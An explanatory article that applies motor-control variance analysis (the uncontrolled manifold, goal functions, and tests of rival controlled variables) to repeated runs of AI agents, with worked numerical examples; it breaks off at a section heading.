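# Goal-preserving and goal-violating variation in repeated runs of AI agents

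## Repeated attempts and the many ways to reach one goal

Repeated attempts at a task rarely come out alike. Some differences between them leave the result intact, while others spoil it. For example, a person might press on two force sensors, one finger on each, with the goal of making the forces add up to 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Four newtons from the left finger and six from the right meet the goal, as do six and four, but six and six miss it because they add up to 12.

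The example comes from motor control, the study of how the nervous system produces movement. *Motor Synergies and Their Changes with Practice* (Latash, Jaric and colleagues, 2004) uses it to explain a way of sorting variation. The two finger forces are the elemental variables, the quantities that can vary separately from one attempt to the next. Their sum is the task variable, the quantity the goal is about. All the pairs that add up to 10 (5+5, 4+6, 7.5+2.5 and infinitely many others) form the goal-equivalent set. On a graph with one finger's force along each axis, this set is a straight line sloping downwards, and the motor literature calls it the uncontrolled manifold or the goal equivalent manifold. Variation between attempts is goal-preserving if it stays on the line and goal-violating if it leaves the line. Latash and colleagues call these "good" and "bad" variance.

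The size of a difference doesn't determine whether it preserves or violates the goal. If two fingers must produce a total force of 10 newtons, moving from 5+5 to 7+3 changes each finger's force by two newtons but keeps the total at 10. A shift to 6+5 is smaller, since only one finger changes and only by one newton, but it misses the goal because the total is now 11.

Over many attempts, the pairs of forces form a cloud of points on the graph. If one finger presses too hard and the other is then as likely to be above its own average as below it, the cloud is round. If the other finger tends to ease off, the errors partly cancel in the total and the cloud stretches along the line. Motor researchers call this compensation a synergy. *Use of the Uncontrolled Manifold (UCM) Approach to Understand Motor Variability* (Scholz and Schöner, 2014) gives the example of a rescuer compressing an infant's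 chest with the index and middle fingers. When one finger pushes harder, the other has to push less. The rescuer could instead try to keep each finger's force the same every time, but experiments on finger forces have repeatedly found compensation.

### Redundancy and Bernstein's problem

A task is redundant when it has more elemental variables than its goal fixes. When two fingers must produce a required total force, the goal leaves open only how they divide that force. Ordinary movements leave far more open. *Choosing Actions* (Rosenbaum, Chapman and colleagues, 2013) counts the variables involved in pressing an elevator button. Eight numbers describe the button: three for its position, three for its orientation, one for its width and one for the force it needs. The upper arm can rotate in three ways and the forearm in two, and the finger joints, spine, hips, knees and ankles add more.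 Infinitely many postures put the fingertip on the button, infinitely many paths lead to each posture, and a person can move along each path at any number of speeds.

The Russian neurophysiologist Nikolai Bernstein asked how the nervous system settles on one of the many ways to reach a goal. This is the degrees-of-freedom problem, where a degree of freedom is one independent way in which a system can vary. Bernstein also described practice as "repetition without repetition". *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* (Latash, 2012) explains this phrase largely by redundancy, since repeated attempts share a goal but differ in how the joints and muscles move.

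Bernstein's best-known evidence came from professional blacksmiths in the 1920s. They had struck a chisel with a hammer hundreds of times a day for years, yet their strokes still varied. The path of the hammer's tip, however, varied less than the paths of the arm's joints. Since the brain sends no signals to a hammer, Bernstein concluded that the joints were correcting one another's errors. The inference is good, but the comparison behind it is shaky. As Scholz and Schöner point out, joint motions are measured in radians across up to ten joint angles, while the hammer's motion is measured in metres in three dimensions, so it is unclear what it means for one to vary more than the other. They instead compare two kinds of joint variation in the same units, the kind that moves the hammer and the kind that does not, and the mathematics for separating them starts from this distinction.

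Bernstein saw redundancy as a problem the nervous system has to eliminate. A later school calls this spare freedom abundance and considers it useful. *Affordances for throwing*, an analysis of throwing movements, calls it "a feature, not a bug". Latash gives two reasons why it is useful. It lets a person do a second thing at once, such as opening a door with the elbow while the hand of the same arm holds a mug of coffee level. It also absorbs disturbances. In an early study of quick-draw pistol shooting, the experimenters stretched a rubber band across each shooter's elbow, and most of the shooters hit the target at the first attempt, without practice. The band changed the arm's movement a good deal, but mostly in ways that did not affect the aim.

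People do not use all the freedom they have, though. In the two-finger task, nobody presses with 10 newtons from one finger and zero from the other, although that would satisfy the goal. Latash suspects that some further preference, such as economy of effort, keeps attempts near the middle of the line. So a pattern of variation can reflect more than the goal the experimenter set.

### Agents, runs and traces

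An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe an agent as running in a loop. The model produces text, and the program interprets that text as an action, such as a database query. A tool carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model, which produces more text. This repeats until the agent stops.

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from the same starting conditions as the other attempts. A trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's actions in one run, such as its tool calls with their arguments. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls a run a "trial" and also counts the model's written reasoning as part of the trace. The guide separates the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may finish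 by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

In an invented case comparable to the two-finger example, a customer of an online shop returns a pair of shoes and wants a refund. The order came to 48 dollars, including 8 for delivery, which the shop does not refund, so the correct refund is 40 dollars. In run 1, the agent looks up the customer, then the order, and refunds 40 dollars. In run 2, it looks up the order, then the customer, and also refunds 40 dollars. In run 3, it looks up the customer, then the order, as in run 1, but refunds 48 dollars.

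Here the elemental variables are the agent's separate choices: which record to open first, what to search for, and what figure to put in the payment call. The task variable is the amount refunded. Runs 1 and 2 lie in the goal-equivalent set, but run 3 does not. Someone grouping the runs by how similar their traces look would still pair run 1 with run 3, because those traces have the same tool calls in the same order and differ by only one digit.

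Whether a variation preserves or violates the goal depends on how the goal is defined. If the shop forbids staff to open an order before checking who is asking, run 2 breaks a rule, and the swapped lookups are no longer harmless. Such a rule is realistic, since Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent requires an identity check and a confirmation message as well as the payment. In the finger experiments the experimenter sets one number as the goal, but for an agent someone first has to decide which requirements the goal includes.

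### Why identical instructions give different runs

The most direct cause of variation between runs is chance, which designers include deliberately. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal describe a toy refund agent with made-up scores, in which each possible action is a single token. Looking up the order has a probability of 0.64, passing the case to a human 0.20, asking the customer a question 0.14 and refusing the request 0.02, so more than a third of runs would begin with something other than the lookup. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the likeliest tokens. Halving it in this example raises the probability of the lookup to 0.87.

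Small differences then grow, because the model computes each token from the ones before it, and each action changes what the agent sees afterwards. A different token may change only the phrasing in a chat, but in an agent it may lead to a query that fetches both active and pending accounts instead of only active ones. Hydari and Iqbal therefore advise separating differences in wording from differences in action. That is sensible but not sufficient, since the swapped lookups in run 2 are a difference in action and the payment is still right.

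Repeated runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment in which a large open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

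The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. When the Thinking Machines Lab researchers replaced the routines responsible with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical, though generating them took longer. Others have since built the fix into SGLang, a widely available program for running models, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes.

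Rounding matters most when no token is close to certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

The surroundings can also change between runs. Databases gain rows, web pages change, tools time out, and the clock moves on. Fixing the seed, the number that makes a computer's random draws repeatable, prevents none of these changes. Hydari and Iqbal recommend freezing the surroundings or replaying recorded tool results, and add that without this a repeated run is not the same experiment. If the shop's records changed between two refund runs, the difference between the traces may be due more to the records than to the agent. Experiments on people have a similar problem that no laboratory can remove because, as Latash notes, every trial starts from a slightly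 different state of the body. A tester can restore a software environment far more exactly than a laboratory can restore the state of a person's body.

### Two questions that a success rate leaves open

The pattern of variation across repeated attempts may show what a system is pursuing, and there is some reason to think it does for people. In *Stability of performance in a hierarchical system during isometric force production*, De, Hu and colleagues (2025) had fourteen young adults press with two fingers of each hand while a screen displayed the total force, the force of each hand, or both. The participants' finger forces varied in a way that kept the displayed forces stable, but not the forces they couldn't see. An observer who knew only the finger forces might have worked out which display was on. Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this kind for AI agents, so what follows about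 them is, for now, argument by analogy.

The second question is whether the pattern can distinguish robust competence from brittle behaviour. Competence is robust if the agent still succeeds when conditions change slightly or its usual route is lost, whereas brittle behaviour succeeds only by one route or because of incidental details. The pistol shooters with the rubber band were robust in this sense.

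Evaluations usually report an agent's success rate, the share of its runs that pass a success check, which answers neither question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this kind of average does not distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at random. They propose measuring separately whether repeated runs agree in their outcomes and whether they agree in the paths taken. This is an improvement, but agreement between paths is not the same as agreement about the goal. One of their measures compares how often each type of action occurs, and by that measure the three refund runs would be identical despite the wrong payment.

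Two refund agents can pass every test, and so have the same success rate, while pursuing different goals. One calculates the refund from the order and the shop's policy. The other pays whatever the customer asks for, and passes only because the customers in the test happen to ask for the right amount.

Suppose two agents both work out the sum correctly every time. One always begins with the customer record and has no other way to find an order, while the other sometimes begins with the order number instead. Both score 100 per cent, but if the customer database goes down, only the second agent can still find orders.

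## The goal-equivalent set and how the variance is split

Scholz and Schöner developed the uncontrolled manifold method in the 1990s to measure how much of the variation across a set of attempts preserves the goal and how much violates it. The method expresses both in terms of the elemental variables alone, which avoids the mismatch of units in Bernstein's comparison of joints and hammer.

### The function, the Jacobian and the null space

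The analyst begins by choosing the elemental variables and a candidate for the task variable. Let n be the number of elemental variables and d be how many numbers it takes to state the task variable. When two fingers produce a total force, n is 2 and d is 1. *Affordances for throwing* uses seven joint angles (three at the shoulder, one at the elbow and three at the wrist), so n is 7. There, d is 3 if the candidate task variable is the position of the hand, and 1 if it is the speed of the ball at release. The method needs n to be larger than d, because otherwise the goal leaves no freedom to analyse.

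Next, the analyst writes the task variable as a function of the elemental variables. For the fingers, this is total = left + right. For an arm, it takes some trigonometry. If nobody has a usable formula, the analyst can fit one to the recorded attempts by regression.

The third step is to work out the Jacobian, a table with d rows and n columns that shows how sensitive the task variable is to each elemental variable. Each entry is the change in one task quantity per unit of a small change in one elemental variable, while the others stay fixed. In the two-finger task the Jacobian has a single row, [1 1], because an extra newton from either finger adds one newton to the total. The effect of several changes at once is the sum of each change multiplied by its entry. If the left finger adds 2 newtons and the right finger drops 1, the total changes by 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1 newton.

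The combinations of changes that have no effect make up the null space of the Jacobian. For the fingers, a change of a on the left and b on the right has no effect when a + b = 0, meaning that one finger adds as much force as the other removes. On the graph of finger forces, these changes run along the goal-equivalent line.

The null space has n − d dimensions, as long as none of the task quantities is determined by the others. The directions at right angles to it form its orthogonal complement, which has d dimensions. In the two-finger example, the null space and its complement each have one dimension, and the complement is the direction in which both fingers press harder, or both press more softly, by the same amount. In the throwing example, seven joint angles leave a four-dimensional null space for hand position and a six-dimensional one for release speed.

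### Splitting five runs

To illustrate the remaining steps, suppose someone aims for a total of 10 newtons in each of five runs, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic short. On average, each finger produces 5 newtons. The fifth column of the table gives each run's deviation from that average, left finger first, and the last two columns split the deviation into distances along and across the goal-equivalent set.

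| Run | Left (N) | Right (N) | Total (N) | Deviation from average | Along the set | Across the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 | (−1, +1) | −1.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 10 | (+1, −1) | +1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 | (−2, +2.5) | −3.18 | +0.35 |
| 5 | 7 | 2.5 | 9.5 | (+2, −2.5) | +3.18 | −0.35 |

Splitting a deviation in this way is called projection. Projecting a deviation onto a direction gives how far it extends in that direction. The calculation uses an arrow of length 1 in that direction. Along the set, the arrow is (0.707, −0.707), since 0.707² + 0.707² is 1. Multiplying each number in run 4's deviation, (−2, 2.5), by the matching number in the arrow and adding the results gives −2 × 0.707 + 2.5 × (−0.707) = −3.18. The arrow across the set is (0.707, 0.707), and the same calculation gives 0.35. So run 4 deviated mostly in how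 the force was divided between the fingers, and only a little in the total force.

The variance in each direction is the average of the squared distances. Along the set, the squares are 2, 2, 0, 10.125 and 10.125, which add up to 24.25, and dividing by the five runs gives a variance of 4.85. Across the set, the squares are 0, 0, 0, 0.125 and 0.125, which gives a variance of 0.05. Because the two directions are at right angles, these variances add up to the total variance of 4.9, which is also the sum of the variances of the left finger (2.0) and the right finger (2.9).

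The last step is to divide each variance by the number of dimensions it covers. With N runs, the two results are:

V_UCM = (sum of squared distances along the set) / (N × (n − d))

V_ORT = (sum of squared distances across the set) / (N × d)

UCM stands for uncontrolled manifold and ORT for orthogonal. With two fingers, both dimension counts are 1, so dividing by them changes nothing. The division matters for the throwing arm, where six dimensions preserve the release speed and one changes it. If the joints varied equally in every direction, with no coordination, the null space would still hold six times as much variance as the direction that changes the speed. Dividing the variances by 6 and 1 makes the two values equal in this case.

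Researchers then compare the two variances, most simply by taking the ratio V_UCM / V_ORT. For the five runs, this ratio is 4.85 / 0.05 = 97. A ratio of 1 means that the elemental variables vary as much in directions that change the task variable as in directions that preserve it.

Latash and colleagues use a normalised index instead, the difference between the two variances divided by the total variance per dimension:

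ΔV = (V_UCM − V_ORT) / V_TOT

The total variance of the five runs is 4.9 over two dimensions, or 2.45 per dimension, so the index is 4.8 / 2.45, or about 1.96. The index has a maximum of n/(n − d), when all the variance lies along the set, and a minimum of −n/d, when it all lies across the set. For two fingers and one total force, these limits are 2 and −2, so 1.96 is close to the maximum.

Pairing the same finger forces differently moves the index to the other end of its range. If the left finger again produces 4, 6, 5, 3 and 7 newtons, but the right finger now produces 4, 6, 5, 2.5 and 7.5, each finger varies exactly as much as before, yet the totals range from 5.5 to 14.5 newtons. The two variances change places, the ratio drops to about 0.01, and the index drops to −1.96. The split therefore depends on how the fingers vary together, which an observer could not learn from either finger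 alone.

Strong results crowd together near the index's upper limit. With two fingers, a ratio of 97 gives an index of 1.96 and a ratio of 1,000 gives 1.996. Researchers often spread such values out with a logarithm before comparing people or conditions. *Same geometry, different dynamics* (Mangalam and Stergiou, 2026) gives a version that works for any pair of limits. The transformed index is half the natural logarithm of the index's distance from its lower limit divided by its distance from its upper limit. The ratio, the index and the transformed index all express the same comparison. In the two-finger task, the transformed index equals half the natural logarithm of the ratio, or 2.29 for the five runs.

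### When the set is curved

The goal-equivalent set for two fingers is a straight line, and the Jacobian is [1 1] everywhere on it. Most movements are less convenient. Mangalam and Stergiou work through an arm with three joints that moves in a flat plane, with segments of length 1, 0.8 and 0.6. The hand's position takes two numbers, so n is 3 and d is 2:

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂) + L₃ cos(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)

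y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂) + L₃ sin(θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)

Here L₁, L₂ and L₃ are the segment lengths, θ₁ is the shoulder angle, and θ₂ and θ₃ are the angles at the elbow and wrist, each measured from the segment before it. One degree of freedom is left over, so the joints can move while the hand stays in place. The postures that keep it there form a curve in the three-dimensional space of joint angles.

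On a curve, the direction that preserves the goal changes from point to point, and so does the Jacobian. The method therefore calculates the Jacobian at one posture, normally the average of all the runs, and replaces the curve with its tangent line there. The null space is the direction of this line.

The straight-line approximation works when runs stay close to their average and fails when they spread widely, because its error grows roughly with the square of the deviation. For an arm scaled to segments of 30, 24 and 18 centimetres, with joints at 45, 30 and 22.5 degrees (the posture Mangalam and Stergiou use), turning the shoulder alone by 1 degree moves the hand about 12 millimetres. The null space at this posture pairs each degree at the shoulder with about −3.6 degrees at the elbow and +4.8 at the wrist. Making all three changes together moves the hand only 0.4 millimetres, but making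 them ten times as large moves it about 4 centimetres, a hundred times as far. An analyst with a full formula for the hand's position can check the approximation by comparing the positions that the Jacobian predicts with those the formula gives.

Within that limit, the calculation is the same as for the fingers. Mangalam and Stergiou simulated 200 runs in which the joints varied at random around the posture, with more variation along the null space than across it, and obtained a ratio of 8.5. The index now ranges from −1.5 to 3, and a ratio of 8.5 corresponds to an index of about 2.1. In another simulation, the deviations drifted slowly over each run instead of jumping about, and the ratio was almost the same, at 8.7, because the variances depend on the size and direction of the deviations but not on their order.

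In *Analysis of Accuracy in Pointing with Redundant Hand-held Tools*, Campolo, Widjaja and colleagues (2013) studied people holding the tip of a pen-like tool steady against an object. The tool's position and orientation take six numbers to describe and the tip's position takes three, so the tool can vary in three dimensions while the tip stays in place. Orientations form a curved space, in which even the average depends on how the analyst writes them down. The researchers compare this problem with map-making, since a ruler that works on a sheet of paper does not work on a globe. They therefore measured deviations along the shortest paths within the curved space. All seven participants varied more in ways that left the tip in place than in ways that moved it. When they worked without an arm support, the variation that left the tip in place grew a lot, while the variation at the tip grew only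 slightly.

Even the average posture can be misleading when people reach the goal in two distinct ways. For example, an arm with two 30-centimetre segments might always touch a point 42 centimetres from the shoulder, with the elbow bent left in half the runs and right in the other half. Averaging the joint angles gives a straight arm, which reaches 60 centimetres. Every run hits the target, but the method would calculate its Jacobian at the average posture, which misses the target by 18 centimetres.

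### The average run as a stand-in for the goal

This method also measures all deviations from the average run, and this second use of the average is more troublesome than the first. John, Dingwell and Cusumano (2016) note in *Error Correction and the Structure of Inter-Trial Fluctuations* that analysts typically take the average movement to represent the goal. The calculation never uses the required value, which is 10 newtons in the finger task.

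If the left finger presses one newton harder in each of the five runs, the forces become (5, 6), (7, 4), (6, 5), (4, 7.5) and (8, 2.5), and the totals become 11, 11, 11, 11.5 and 10.5. Every run now misses the target. But the average run has also moved, from (5, 5) to (6, 5), so each run differs from the average by the same amounts as before. The variances are still 4.85 and 0.05, and their ratio is still 97.

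The method has measured the runs against the line for a total of 11 newtons, which is parallel to the line for 10. *Understanding and Synergy*, a more recent discussion of the two-finger task, explains that the set shifts when an experimenter asks for a different force, and that the cloud of attempts is expected to keep its shape. The shape of the cloud therefore cannot distinguish a person who was asked for 11 newtons and succeeded from one who was asked for 10 and always presses too hard. A high ratio is evidence that something keeps the total steady, but not that it keeps the total at the right value.

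Using the average is still reasonable in many experiments. A person standing up from a chair has no target posture in degrees for each moment of the movement, so the experimenter has no required value to use. Beerse, Bigelow and Barrios (2025), in *Employing a single trial motor equivalent analysis*, consider the average a good stand-in for the goal of a practised skill, but less valid while a person is still learning, because the goal may be changing.

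In Beerse and colleagues' experiment, the choice of reference reversed the result. Twelve young adults who had never done kettlebell swings practised them for a week. The elemental variables were 17 segment angles (including the angle of the kettlebell), and the task variable was the height of the body's centre of mass. The researchers measured deviations from three references: the average of all repetitions in a session's recordings, the average of the first ten repetitions before practice, and the average of the last ten after the week of practice. Goal-violating deviations shrank over the week when measured from the session average or the final average, but grew when measured from the average of the first ten repetitions.

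Beerse and colleagues conclude from the growing deviations that the participants gave up their first way of swinging early on and moved towards a new one, not that practice had made them worse. That is plausible, though the method produces part of the pattern, since the last ten repetitions are bound to lie fairly close to their own average. The participants then switched to a water-filled kettlebell of the same mass but more than twice the diameter. Over these repetitions, their deviations shrank relative to the average for the new kettlebell but not relative to the average they had reached with the metal one, which suggests that they had adopted a different target movement.

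### A goal stated before the data

The alternative is to write down the goal first. *Body-goal Variability Mapping in an Aiming Task* (Cusumano and Cesari, 2006) does this with a goal function, a formula that equals zero when an attempt is perfect. The goal equivalent manifold is the set of all attempts that make the formula zero. For the two fingers, the goal function is left + right − 10, and the manifold is the line where the two forces add up to 10 newtons, regardless of where the runs lie.

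John and colleagues apply the idea to a virtual game of shuffleboard, in which a player pushes a puck along a straight track and lets go. Friction then slows the puck until it stops, ideally on a target 200 centimetres from the start. Only two numbers matter, the puck's position x and its speed v at the moment of release. With distances in units of 20 centimetres and speed rescaled to match, the error is

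e = v²/μ + x − 10

where μ is the strength of the friction. Setting e to zero gives v² = μ(10 − x), a curve on the graph of position against speed. A player who lets go further along the track needs less speed. The curve follows from the physics of the puck, so it would be the same for a person, for a robot with a single moving part, or for a machine that picked positions and speeds at random.

A goal function also determines how much error a deviation causes. At each point on the shuffleboard curve, a small deviation at right angles to the curve produces an error at the target that is √(1 + (2v/μ)²) times as large. John and colleagues call this factor the passive sensitivity, because it depends only on the task and not on how the player corrects mistakes. The factor is smaller when v is smaller, so the same deviation causes a smaller error in a late, slow release than in an early, fast one.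 Two players with equally large deviations across the curve can therefore have different scores. For the two fingers, the factor is √2 everywhere. The variance of 0.05 across the set corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.22 newtons, so the total force typically varies by 0.32 newtons.

*Do Humans Optimally Exploit Redundancy to Control Step Variability in Walking?* (Dingwell, John and Cusumano, 2010) defines a goal function for walking on a treadmill, in which stride length divided by stride time equals the speed of the belt. The experimenter sets that speed before anyone steps on, so the manifold is fixed independently of the data, but this does not guarantee that walkers are pursuing that goal. The treadmill only requires them not to drift off the front or the back, which they could manage without keeping a constant speed at every stride. Dingwell and colleagues therefore treat the goal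 function as a hypothesis about the walkers' strategy and test it against rivals.

When the five runs that all pressed too hard are measured from the line for the stated goal of 10 newtons, their average squared distance across the set is 0.55 instead of 0.05. The constant miss accounts for all of the extra 0.5. Dividing 4.85 by 0.55 gives about 8.8, far below 97 but still well above 1, so the ratio alone could be mistaken for a sign of good performance. It is better to report the average error, here 1 newton, alongside the two variances.

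Goal-function studies do not always take this precaution. John and colleagues assume that a skilled player is perfect on average and measure fluctuations around a point on the curve. If a player were consistently off target, that assumption would be false, but we could detect this with the goal function because the average of e would not be zero.

In the invented refund case, the goal function could be the amount refunded minus 40 dollars. If an agent refunds 48 dollars in every run, the goal function equals 8 each time, but an analysis based on the agent's average would find no goal-violating variation because no run deviates from that average.

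## Finding the controlled variable by testing rival goals

An analyst needs a goal in mind to write down a goal function. When nobody knows what a person or animal is trying to do, the analyst can list several candidate goals, split the variation in the same attempts once for each candidate, and compare the results.

Testing rival goals relies on two assumptions. First, a system that pursues a particular value of a variable corrects deviations from that value. Second, small disturbances push the elemental variables in all directions. A system that mainly corrects the deviations affecting its goal therefore leaves less variation across the goal-equivalent set than along it. If both assumptions hold, the best-supported candidate goal is the one with the strongest contrast between these two kinds of variation.

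In the five invented runs with two fingers, the ratio of variance along the goal-equivalent set to variance across it was 97 for the goal of a steady total force. If the candidate goal is instead a steady left-finger force, with the right finger ignored, the set contains all pairs with the same left force. The variance across it is then that of the left finger (2.0), the variance along it is that of the right finger (2.9), and the ratio is only 1.45. For a steady difference between the two forces, the ratio drops to about 0.01. An observer who had never heard the instructions would pick the total force as the goal because it has the highest ratio.

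The premises lead from a goal to a pattern of variation, but the observer infers the goal from the pattern. This is an inference to the best explanation, so it is only as strong as the case against other explanations, such as one finger already being less steady than the other.

In this field, "controlled" means stabilised, and stability comes in degrees. A stable variable returns to its value after a disturbance, and the more reliably it returns, the less it varies between attempts. Researchers usually reject candidates whose ratio is 1 or lower and rank the rest by how controlled they are. The name "uncontrolled manifold" is therefore a little too strong, because people may still restrain their movements along the set, though less than across it.

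### Standing up from a chair

Scholz and Schöner describe this comparison of rival task variables as a way to find out which ones matter most to a performance. They first made it in 1999, with people standing up from a chair. Standing up involves all the major joints of the body and has no obvious candidate for the controlled variable, unlike reaching for a cup, where the position of the hand is an obvious choice.

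The two researchers tested three candidates for the controlled variable. The first was the body's centre of mass, which a person has to keep over the feet to avoid falling. The second was the head, since a steady head makes it easier to see and to sense balance. The third was the hand, which they included partly because they expected it to fail the test. They tested horizontal and vertical movement separately.

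Nine healthy adults aged 22 to 28 stood up quickly from a seat under three conditions: on a firm platform, in stiff ski boots that severely restricted the ankles, and on a padded block less than 8 centimetres wide. They could move their arms freely but could not push off from their knees or swing their arms down and back, which would have hidden a marker from the cameras. Eight angles described each posture as seen from the side, from the foot up to the head and out to the forearm. The researchers selected the ten attempts per condition that were most alike in duration, stretched them to a common length, and compared the postures 45, 60 and 75 per cent of the way through. The 45 per cent point came just before the person left the seat.

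The evidence clearly favoured the centre of mass as the controlled variable. Its ratio was well above 1 in every condition and at every stage, and generally more than twice the ratio for the head or the hand. The hand's ratio was higher than expected and usually exceeded the head's. The researchers suggest that their restriction on arm movements may have made people control their hands more than they otherwise would.

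The ratio shows that the joints varied a good deal in combinations that left the centre of mass where it was. This counts against the explanation that the centre of mass was steady only as a by-product of people repeating every joint movement precisely. Comparing the paths in centimetres would not have provided this evidence. The path of the centre of mass varied least, followed by the head and then the hand, but precise joint movements could also have produced that order.

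The researchers had expected a stronger contrast when balancing was harder, especially on the narrow block, but the condition had little effect overall. In the vertical direction, the contrast was stronger with ski boots than on the block, which they could not explain. They suspect that people change what they control only after practising a sufficiently difficult task, but the experiment gave no evidence for this.

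The head results show that the conclusion can depend heavily on how a candidate is defined. After people left the seat, the ratio for the head's horizontal position was above 1, so they were stabilising it to some extent. The ratio for its vertical position was below 1. When the researchers tested both directions together as a single two-dimensional position, the ratio was again generally below 1. If they had tested only this combined position, they would have concluded that people were not controlling the head at all.

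An example with made-up variances shows how this happens. Six of the angles affect the head. Suppose the variance is 1 in the direction that moves the head horizontally, 5 in the direction that moves it vertically, and 2 in each of the other four directions. For horizontal position alone, the average variance along the goal-equivalent set is (5 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 2.6 and the variance across it is 1, so the ratio is 2.6. For both directions together, the average along the set is 2 and the average across it is (1 + 5) / 2 = 3, so the ratio falls to 0.67 because the large vertical variance now counts across the set, where it outweighs the small horizontal variance.

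A variable can also be steady despite a low ratio. The height of the head varied about as little as its horizontal position did. Towards the end of the movement the joints are nearly straight, so small changes in their angles hardly raise or lower the head. People therefore had little reason to correct these changes.

The choice of elemental variables also matters. The 1999 analysis measured the angle of each body segment from the horizontal to simplify the equations. Scholz and Schöner later argued for using the angles between neighbouring segments, because the body has receptors for joint angles and because bending the ankle alone changes the angle of every segment above it. They accept that switching between the two kinds of angle changes the shape of the cloud of attempts. The exact ratios for standing up therefore depend on a choice they later argued against, although the centre of mass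 had a large lead.

The method identified the controlled variable more specifically when success depended on a single quantity. Scholz, Schöner and Latash (2000), in *Identifying the control structure of multijoint coordination during pistol shooting*, recorded seven joint angles of the arm while people fired a laser pistol at a target. The best candidate was the direction of the barrel relative to a line from the gun to the target, which determines whether the shot hits. People stabilised this direction throughout the movement, even before the gun was pointing at the target. They also stabilised the position of the gun and the arm's centre of mass early and midway through the movement, but not at the moment of firing. They could instead have hit the target by repeating the same arm posture every time.

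### Holding speed or holding position on a treadmill

In both experiments, the researchers compared postures across attempts and ignored the order of the attempts. On a treadmill, each stride follows directly from the last, so an observer can also see how a walker responds to an error.

Dingwell and colleagues recorded seventeen young adults walking at five speeds, from 80 to 120 per cent of each person's preferred speed. Each usable trial contained about 270 strides. The variation fitted the proposed goal of matching the belt's speed at every stride, because stride length and stride time varied far more in combinations that kept the speed constant than in combinations that changed it. Saving energy alone could not explain this pattern. On a plot of stride length against stride time, moving away from the most energy-efficient stride raises energy use by about the same amount in every direction,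 so walkers who cared only about energy should have produced a roughly round cloud of points.

#### Persistence and anti-persistence

If a walker takes a stride that is slightly too long, the next stride may also be too long, may be too short, or may be unrelated in length. Deviations are persistent if the next deviation tends to be in the same direction, and anti-persistent if it tends to be in the opposite direction.

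Dingwell and colleagues measured this with detrended fluctuation analysis. The analyst keeps a running total of the deviations, cuts it into windows of n strides, fits a straight line within each window and measures the typical distance F between the total and the line. This distance grows roughly as a power of the window length:

F(n) ∝ n^α

The scaling exponent α is ½ when deviations are unrelated, and windows four times as long then have distances twice as large. Persistent deviations accumulate and raise α above ½, while anti-persistent ones cancel and lower it. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random step. This corresponds to an α of 1½, and windows four times as long have distances eight times as large.

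The link to control is easiest to see in a simplified rule for how a walker corrects errors:

next deviation = (1 − g) × current deviation + new random error

The gain g is the fraction of a deviation that the walker corrects in one stride. If g is 0, the walker corrects nothing and the errors accumulate into a random walk. A gain between 0 and 1 leaves part of each deviation in place, which makes the series persistent. At a gain of 1, only the new random error remains and α is ½. A walker with a gain above 1 overshoots, which makes the series anti-persistent. With a gain of 1.24, for example, a stride 5 centimetres per second too fast leads, on average, to one 1.2 centimetres per second too slow.

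In the recordings, stride length and stride time were both persistent, but speed was slightly anti-persistent, with exponents between about 0.4 and 0.5. Walkers let their strides stay long or short for a while, provided length and time changed together, but corrected errors in speed almost immediately.

#### Artificial walks

To test rival ways of staying on the belt, Dingwell and colleagues built surrogate data, which are artificial walks made by rearranging or randomising the recorded ones. They made twenty of each kind for every trial and checked that none would have gone off the belt.

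One kind shuffled the stride lengths and stride times separately, which kept the average and spread of each but broke the link between them. The cloud of strides became roughly round and the exponents were all close to ½, quite unlike real walking. Another kind preserved the persistence of the lengths and times but still made them independent of each other, and it did not match real walking either.

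The remaining kind shuffled whole strides, so that each length stayed with its own time. This tested whether long strides take longer for mechanical reasons, without any stride-to-stride correction. Shuffling changes only the order of the points on the graph of length against time, so the variance ratio stays the same. But no stride in the shuffled walk responds to the one before it. Dingwell and colleagues conclude that relying on variance ratios alone can easily lead to wrong inferences about control. This is a serious limitation for the experiments on standing up and shooting, which relied on the variance split alone.

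#### Simulated walkers

Dingwell and colleagues then simulated walkers that followed explicit rules. They started from the minimum intervention principle, which says that a controller should correct only the errors that affect its goal, because correction takes effort. A simulated walker that corrected only speed drifted between long, slow strides and short, quick ones far more than people do. Adding a mild preference for one stride brought this variation close to the human level, but the exponent for speed was still about ½, higher than people's. Only a walker with a gain of 1.24 reproduced the slight overshooting seen in people.

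The variances could not have distinguished the last two simulated walkers, because both were compatible with the human data. The researchers chose the overshooting model's gain to match people, so its success is weaker evidence than it may seem. It shows that overshooting could produce the pattern, but other rules might too.

#### Why speed won

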